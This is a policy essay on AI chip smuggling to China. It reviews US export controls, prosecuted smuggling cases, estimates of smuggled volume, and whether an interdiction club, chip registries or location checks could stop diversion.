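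Unlike Khan's network, chip smugglers deal in a product that companies all over the world buy legally and in bulk, so a large order does not look odd in itself. Whether the order is legal depends mostly on who will use the chips and where.

### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to send chips such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, or servers that contain them, to China or Hong Kong. The requirement still applies after the chips leave the United States, so a Malaysian company that resells such a server to China without a licence also breaks American law. But the American requirement does not give Malaysian customs officers, who enforce Malaysian law, the power to inspect a shipment.

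In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had exposed a network smuggling Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China (The Wire China, 2026). Selling H200s to China without a licence is still illegal. The prospect of a lawful supply could make smuggling them less profitable, but it doesn't reduce demand for the more powerful B200.

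The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that BIS never enforced. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes China.

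The rule also covers buyers who never take delivery of a chip. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, without any cargo crossing a border. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Exporters now need a licence to supply an overseas data centre that sells significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The restriction does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The Straits Times expected it to hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres, in *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

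The licence requirement for the five countries matters most for smuggling. In one Los Angeles case, prosecutors said the exporters had labelled their shipments for Malaysia or Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. Officials can now examine the supposed customer before the chips leave. They may still believe a well-forged application, and the requirement does not apply to sales inside the United States, where some smugglers buy their chips.

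### Operation Gatekeeper

Between October 2024 and May 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a Houston company called Hao Global, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

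Court papers described by The Wire China show how one purchase began. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 Nvidia baseboards, circuit boards that carry eight chips each. The order included 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at about $23,000 a chip. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, the first for 32 boards.

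Prosecutors allege that the network also used straw buyers, who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that could receive them without a licence. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly had workers at several American warehouses replace the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist. The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. The local Texas news site Covering Katy reports that Hsu routed chips through Singapore and Malaysia.

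Federal officers detained some of the equipment. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly directed discussions about what story his company could tell to get it released. The Justice Department said it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash but did not give separate figures, so the value of the seized chips is unclear.

According to Covering Katy, Hsu and his company paid $53 million for chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Much of the $160 million total therefore seems to be orders that Hsu never fully paid for. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Gong and Yuan had only been arrested and charged when the department announced the case that December. The department did not explain in its announcement what first alerted investigators.

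### The Super Micro servers

The largest American case of 2026 involves servers worth many times more. In March, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, general manager of the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

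The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang got executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

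Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they have not said that all of them did.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

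Company-1 also needed servers to show the auditors. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 of them in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and the real machines had already gone to China.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December. The day before, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

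The replicas probably did not fool investigators for long. The attorney general said on 8 December 2026 that the investigation had run for more than a year, which would mean it began before the inspection. But the inspection came about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China, so even a perfect inspection could only have found them missing. The published accounts of the case do not mention anyone stopping a shipment on the way.

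Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. His plea makes the outline of the scheme more credible, but no court has yet tested the charges against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large.

Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December, when they charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used companies he controlled to hide that he was ordering servers for the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and for customers in China. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The department also said that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The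 Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

### Other cases

Alleged smuggling routes repeatedly pass through the same countries. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Prosecutors say the chips travelled through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). Three other people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from another California company and ship them through Thailand (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

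Some of the disguises were crude. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors said the supposed buyer of the chips was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. Chinese sellers have told journalists that they relabel shipments as tea or toys.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China. If the count is right, the other 56 did not, but EconoTimes does not report whether officials stopped them.

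Russia has obtained chips in a similar way. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that smugglers used an Indian pharmaceutical company to send Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, in six months.

### How many chips get through

In the best-known estimate, Grunewald and Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, but thought it could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases, so the figures are not a count of confirmed shipments.

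Grunewald and Fist drew some of their evidence from reports by six news outlets, which described individual orders such as one for 2,400 H100s in servers worth $120 million. A Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips for listings of servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024.

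The marketplace figure is weak evidence. Several sellers may advertise the same chips, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate their stock. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable", yet they also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, a confidence that a range starting at 10,000 doesn't justify.

As a rough comparison, later prosecutions involve a total of $1.25 billion, made up of $510 million in the Super Micro case, $300 million in the California arrest, $50 million that Hsu reportedly got to China and $390 million in a Singapore case. The 2,400 H100s in servers cost $50,000 a chip, and at that price $1.25 billion would buy about 25,000 chips. This is less than a fifth of the central estimate for 2024, even though the cases cover more than one year. Either most smuggling goes undetected, which is plausible, or the central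 estimate is too high. If all $2.5 billion of Company-1's servers went to China, that one buyer would add roughly another 40,000 chips.

Even 140,000 chips would have been a small part of China's supply. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the computing power China acquired for training AI in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Their median estimate for running finished models was 6%. The rest came from chips made for the Chinese company Huawei and from H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip that China could import legally that year.

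Grunewald and Fist found reports that smuggled chips cost Chinese buyers little more than Americans paid for legal ones, and that delivery took weeks rather than months. Persbo and Davis proposed judging the PSI by whether enforcement raises the cost of trafficking. By that test, the chip rules achieved very little in 2024.

### Nvidia's position

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according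 to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Both of Huang's statements could be true, because the law requires fairly little of a chip company. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. Grunewald and Fist argue that this encourages companies to check their customers just enough to avoid liability, even though the companies are best placed to trace their own products. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to penalise companies that ignore warning signs.

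Huang said that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof of smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Five days after Huang's statement, prosecutors made their allegations about the company public. They presumably had evidence that Nvidia lacked, since they can use subpoenas and search warrants, while Nvidia has to rely on its customers' cooperation.

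On 30 November, shortly before the hearing, Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. Super Micro's experience suggests that such an officer may not be enough. The company's compliance team noticed the suspicious orders, but executives allegedly worked around the team.

### Transit states and American inspectors

Southeast Asian governments can seize chips in their own ports, but only if somebody has broken a local law.

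Singapore has used its fraud laws to prosecute suspected diversion of AI servers. In early 2025 it arrested three men over servers worth $390 million and charged them with deceiving the suppliers about who would use the servers. Because the alleged offence was deceiving the suppliers, the case did not depend on a Singaporean ban on exporting the chips. But such charges usually come after the goods have left.

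Malaysia went further in July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. Malaysian officers who find undeclared chips now have a domestic rule to enforce, which the police did not have against the factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts. Finding the chips is still difficult because a server in an unmarked box looks like other freight.

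The American rule of November 2026 puts more pressure on both countries. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or sanctions on particular companies. Two Singaporean ministries replied that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). A government spokesperson treated the chip restrictions as foreign law, saying Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to violate "the laws of other countries", as Ang reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026).

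The United States has very few people of its own to check where chips end up. In 2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, working in China, Hong Kong, India, Singapore and Taiwan. Of the five countries in the November rule, only Singapore had any of these officers, so one would apparently have to travel from another country to inspect a warehouse in Malaysia or Thailand. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers in May 2024.

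Limited funding is part of the problem. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than twice what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. Besides a larger budget, they recommended rewards for whistleblowers, software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, and a requirement to notify BIS whenever a restricted chip is exported or changes hands.

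Notification would help most while the chips are still in a third country, where BIS can ask to see them and the local authorities can seize them. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, so BIS has little chance of recovering a server once it is there.

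## Could a club of states stop AI hardware bound for non-members?

The best time to recover a smuggled server is before it reaches the buyer's country, which is also when PSI members try to stop weapons cargo. Like-minded states could in principle form a similar group, an interdiction club, and agree to stop AI hardware from reaching non-members. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for such a club, but two proposals contain parts of one, and the United States has already built a coalition around the AI supply chain.

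### Two proposals and a coalition

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without international safeguards. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country unless a new International AI Agency had found that the country was following the agency's safety rules. A country that later complied could start buying again.

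Belfield proposes building the agreement in four phases. Members would first give each chip a unique ID and keep a registry of transfers, which could begin with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). They would then add a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and random audits to check it. In the third phase, members would require security features on the chips, and in the fourth they would withhold chips from countries outside the agency. The plan focuses much more on sellers and their records than on cargo in transit.

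*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) went further. It is a full draft treaty, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. Under Article V, any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility, and members must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Under Article VI, inspectors track new chips from the factory to installation. By default, sales between members are approved and sales to non-members are denied.

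Article XII lists what members may do if someone seems to be building superintelligence anyway. These options include cyber sabotage, military strikes and "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters", normally after sanctions and other measures have failed. The draft never mentions the PSI, and its precedents for Article XII are UN sanctions and military or cyber attacks on Iraq and Iran, none of which is a seizure in transit. It allows interdiction but doesn't specify a procedure, including whom to ask for permission to search a ship or aircraft and how long to wait for an answer, which are the main things the American boarding agreements settle.

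The two plans also differ on China. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition together, each with a veto. The PSI's founders deliberately left China out, and Belfield thinks an AI agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Most reported chip smuggling ends in China, so a club without China would face the same problem American officials face now. If China joined, it would help stop the smuggling, and the remaining non-members would have much less money and industry. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

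The existing coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven signatories and says they were chosen for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, for instance, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, took part without signing. The coalition covers minerals, energy, factories and data centres, and offers members help buying American AI products.

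Pax Silica coordinates supply and does not interdict anything. The closest its declaration comes to interdiction, as quoted by Asia Times, is a sentence about the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", which leaves each country with its own rules. Cytera, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, says the coalition still needs clear membership criteria and partner responsibilities. The PSI's founding Statement is also not binding, but it lists what a member should do with a suspect ship.

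Still, Pax Silica has attracted Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, two transit hubs that did not sign the PSI members' 2023 statement on Iran. Signatories agree to different things in the two texts, so the comparison is loose. But it fits the view, shared by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues, that countries will accept controls in return for access to chips. The PSI never had a comparable incentive to offer.

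### What would make the cargo illegal

The PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles and the boarding agreements cover only weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems and related materials, so members could not simply start treating chips as weapons cargo. Servers for an ordinary data centre would not qualify as related materials. A government might argue that servers going to a missile designer do, but it would need evidence about that particular shipment.

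No treaty bans trade in AI chips, and no UN resolution bans it in general. Resolution 2397 of 2017 does prohibit supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment, two broad customs categories that include computers and chips. An officer who finds Nvidia servers bound for Nampo therefore has a UN ban to enforce, but would have none if the servers were bound for Shanghai.

Club members could fill part of this gap by passing matching laws against unlicensed exports and transit of chips to non-members, much as Malaysia did with its permit rule in 2025. Their officers could then seize chips in their own ports and airports and on ships flying their own flags. Members would have to keep updating the list of banned chips. After the first American controls of October 2022, for example, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. *Understanding U.S.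 Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American officials found these chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

Such laws would not reach a non-member's ship on the high seas. The MIRI draft tries to get round this by stretching the UN Charter's right of self-defence to cover pre-emptive action. Members would agree not to treat a justified seizure as aggression, but a non-member would not have agreed to this. A crate of servers is also much further from an imminent attack than the weapons Israel seized on the Karine A. The draft defines the threat very broadly, because it assumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

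The Security Council could provide the missing authority, but this too would depend on China. At present, China would veto a ban on sending chips to China. If it were instead leading a coalition with the United States, as Scher and colleagues imagine, the two could ask the Council to ban chip shipments to non-members, as it did with North Korea, though Russia, France and the United Kingdom could still veto this.

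### Ships or aircraft

The PSI developed around ships, but most AI servers probably travel by air. This is an inference from price and weight, because there is no good public figure for the share. In one reported smuggling order, chips cost about $50,000 each, or $400,000 for an eight-chip server. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms packaged, so the cargo is worth more than $2,000 a kilogram. Air freight usually costs a few dollars a kilogram. For well under 1% of the price, the buyer gets the servers weeks sooner, which matters because they soon go out of date.

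If most servers go by air, warships and boarding agreements are nearly useless against them. A cargo plane flies the 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong in about four hours, which is as long as the Marshall Islands has to answer a boarding request. The plane doesn't need to refuel on the way, and much of the route is over the sea. A country it flies over could order it to land, as PSI members promised to do with suspect aircraft, but few governments would force down a civil aircraft for carrying computers. Some of the freight will also be on passenger flights.

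The best place to stop a server is therefore the airport it leaves from, where local officers can open the crate before take-off. This would make the club more like a customs agreement than a naval coalition, and its most important members would be Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan, rather than Panama and Liberia with their large ship registers. Nearly every state in the region would have to join, because a plane that takes off from a non-member may never land in a member's territory. Smugglers could also fly servers to Vietnam or Laos and drive them across the Chinese border.

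The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* suggests that the United States and its allies help countries prone to transshipment build better export controls and supply-chain monitoring. Unlike boardings at sea, these measures would focus on the countries the cargo passes through.

### Finding the right crate

At Taranto, officials had a list of container numbers, probably thanks to an informant at the factory that made the parts. Khan's network was so small that one well-placed person could reveal a large share of an order, and so specialised that it could not easily replace its people.

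Chips move through a much looser network of sellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, some with server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, and others with distributors. The few major distributors usually sell through many smaller resellers around the world. An informant at one reseller may know about only one order. If the police close that firm, another can place the next order, because reselling a finished server requires no engineering skill.

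The cargo is also less distinctive. An officer who opens a crate will see a server that looks like the many legal ones passing through the same airport. To identify a smuggled server, the officer would have to check its serial number against a record of who is supposed to have it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists diversion from reported transit routes as one method of cheating that inspectors would have to detect. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on shipping documents as having low effectiveness, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. They think language models could do much of the reading, which would make the checks cheaper but would not expose a good forgery.

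However, a few buyers may account for much of the smuggling. The company buying the servers in the Super Micro case ordered $2.5 billion worth, and an informant there would have been more useful than thousands of random searches. Operations on this scale need accountants, freight agents and warehouse workers, any of whom might talk. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also suggest sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers of chips. They expect these to work mainly within a single country, because foreign stings raise problems of sovereignty.

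### How little there is to find

Grunewald and Fist's central estimate was that smugglers got 140,000 chips into China in 2024. With eight chips to a server, that is 17,500 servers, which would weigh about 3,000 tonnes at 170 kilograms each. A Boeing 777 freighter carries about 100 tonnes, so the year's supply would fit on 30 flights, or one every 12 days. By sea, it would fill a few hundred containers, and a large container ship can carry more than 10,000.

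Smugglers would spread the servers over thousands of ordinary flights rather than charter 30 planes. One server is less than 0.2% of a full freighter's load. Smugglers who buy only the circuit boards that hold the chips, as Hsu did, have even less to move.

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s is much harder to police. Two servers hold that many chips, and together they weigh 340 kilograms in their packaging and fit in a delivery van. A third server would exceed the limit, as would a single eight-chip server with Nvidia's newer B200s, which has about as much computing power as 18 H100s. The chips smuggled in 2024 would make 8,750 van loads of 16 chips, or 24 a day.

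The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. They based the 16-chip limit on how long different numbers of chips would take to reach that total, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed. The table combines their times with the weights above.

| H100 chips | Eight-chip servers | Packed weight | Time to reach the banned level |
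|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.34 tonnes | 2 years |
| 100 | 13 | 2.2 tonnes | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 125 | 21 tonnes | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 213 tonnes | 1.2 days |

A developer would probably want hundreds of chips at least, so a smuggler has to make either a few conspicuous shipments or many small ones. A club would have its best chance against an order for 1,000 chips, although even that fills only a fifth of a cargo plane. If the smuggler splits the order into van loads, customs officers are unlikely to catch most of it, and inspectors would have to find the finished data centre instead. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

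### What catching some of it would achieve

A club can be useful without stopping every shipment. Suppose it seizes a share *p* of the chips that smugglers send, and each chip costs them *c* to buy and ship. If they send *N* chips, they pay *cN* and only (1 − *p*)*N* arrive. Each chip that arrives therefore costs them *c*/(1 − *p*), which is 1/(1 − *p*) times the cost without seizures.

If the club catches 30% of smuggled chips, the multiplier is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a $50,000 chip costs about $71,000. To deliver 140,000 chips, smugglers would have to send 200,000, losing 60,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, values the 140,000 chips at $5–7 billion, so the loss would be roughly $2–3 billion.

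That penalty might deter a start-up, but probably not a large company or a government. The club would have to catch half of all shipments to double the cost, and 90% to multiply it by ten. The formula leaves out arrests and frightened suppliers, which would raise the cost further. It also assumes that *p* stays the same, although smugglers would learn which airports to avoid.

If smugglers could not buy extra chips to replace the lost ones, the number delivered would fall from 140,000 to 98,000. But Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips provided only about 10% of the computing power that China acquired for training AI in 2024, so losing 30% of them would have reduced that total by about 3%.

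Seizures do far more damage to a centrifuge plant than to a buyer of AI servers. Suppose a plant needs ten consignments, each containing an essential part, and each has a 30% chance of seizure. The chance that all ten arrive is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Otherwise, the plant can't run until its builders replace the missing parts. If a buyer of AI servers loses three consignments out of ten, the other seven still provide 70% of the computing power.

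The contrast is slightly weaker in practice. The owner of a centrifuge plant can reorder a seized part, so a seizure may only cause a delay, and a data centre needs power, cooling and network equipment as well as chips. But a Chinese buyer can get all three legally, whereas Libya could not easily have found another source of rotors.

A centrifuge plant can run for many years, but Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon falls behind the next. A buyer would therefore have to pay the 43% surcharge again with every new generation, and the club would get another chance to seize a shipment.

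### Few makers, traceable sales and location checks

The strongest argument for controlling chips is that few companies can make them, and governments can watch a handful of factories more easily than thousands of resellers. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Scher and colleagues say that TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips.

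Even so, a factory can sell to the wrong customer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, many times the estimated number of Nvidia chips smuggled in 2024. A search at an airport would have come too late to correct the mistake of approving the customer.

If a chip turned up in the wrong country, a registry of sales would help investigators find the source of the leak by showing who had the chip last. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking customers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A customer who had already resold them couldn't comply. They rate this method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

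Chips can also help prove their location, which no centrifuge part could do. In the method that Avellar and Grunewald favour, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge. The chip answers using a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. If someone moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would measure a delay of at least 25 milliseconds.

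A slow response might only mean that the network is busy, so the test can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it has left. Someone who extracted the secret key could also respond from the approved location while using the chip elsewhere. For an interdiction club, the main limitation is that a chip in a crate has no power and can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method offers little visibility during shipping and storage. Officials would learn that a batch was missing only when it failed to respond, perhaps weeks after it crossed the border. They could then investigate the reseller and watch for the next shipment.

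Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that chips could disable themselves after crossing a border without authorisation, though they do not expect perfect security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which chips sold outside a group of member states could show that their owners were using them within agreed limits. If either worked, a club would depend less on seizures, because a smuggled chip would be worth less on arrival.

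The United States is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would apply to advanced chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip or a periodic audit of the buyer's site.

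Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic audits may be too predictable. The Super Micro case supports this objection, because the smugglers allegedly put false labels on replica servers the day before an inspection. If the Commerce Department chose only scheduled audits, the law could do little to prevent the same trick.

The industry disputes whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing,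 and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's was the last approval that three export-control bills needed. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among the three under consideration in November. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but its main requirement might not take effect until late 2027.

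The act would not shut down a smuggled chip, so one that reached China could keep working after failing its location check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the wording it cites only says that the bill should not be read as requiring them.

### What no seizure reaches

Even if a club stopped every shipment, non-members could still rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in a member state. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this for Chinese companies, and the MIRI draft would let non-members rent chips only under monitoring, with a complete ban as an option. Both approaches depend on monitoring customers and what they run, which customs officers do not do.

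Non-members can also make their own chips. Chinese companies already do, and seizures could speed this up by making imported chips scarcer and more expensive. The MIRI draft addresses this with controls on chip-making equipment, which are stricter than its controls on chips because a factory can keep producing chips for years.

Finally, anyone can copy a trained model. Many developers publish their models for download, and no inspection can get a model back once it is public. The MIRI draft therefore aims only to prevent people from training such models much further.

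Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two servers with 16 chips between them could do in three years what now takes 432 chips, and a club would have to find smaller shipments every year. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, and restricting research is far more intrusive than searching freight.

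### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Belfield bases the Secure Chips Agreement on a close comparison between training AI and enriching uranium. Both need an input that is expensive and hard to make, and both need large facilities that outsiders can detect. Belfield concedes that the plan would make much less sense if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips or could spread training over many small sites.

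AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. It has no input that a group of suppliers can withhold from everyone else, as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. And its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The article recommends relying on technical standards and existing regulators instead.

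The second reason is weaker than it looks. The article cites chip smuggling as evidence that governments can't control chips, but Khan smuggled enrichment equipment to several countries and governments did not conclude that nuclear controls were pointless. The article's better argument is that chipmaking may not stay so concentrated. Belfield's figures describe how few companies make the chips and have little bearing on how many resell them, so they support controls at the factory much more than interdiction, which has to work further down the supply chain.

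The third reason is more persuasive because it matches the difference between losing some of a data centre's chips and losing some of a centrifuge plant's parts. For ordinary commercial or military uses of AI, a club could therefore hope to raise a rival's costs and slow it down, but not to deny it the technology.

According to the article, superintelligence might be an exception, because whoever built it first could gain a lasting advantage. Scher and colleagues fear this kind of threshold and write that nobody can be allowed to cross it even once. If they are right, AI would be more like nuclear weapons, but a club that caught 30% or even 90% of smuggled chips would not be enough. The 10% that got through would be 14,000 chips on the 2024 estimate, which by their figures could reach the draft's training limit in less than a day.
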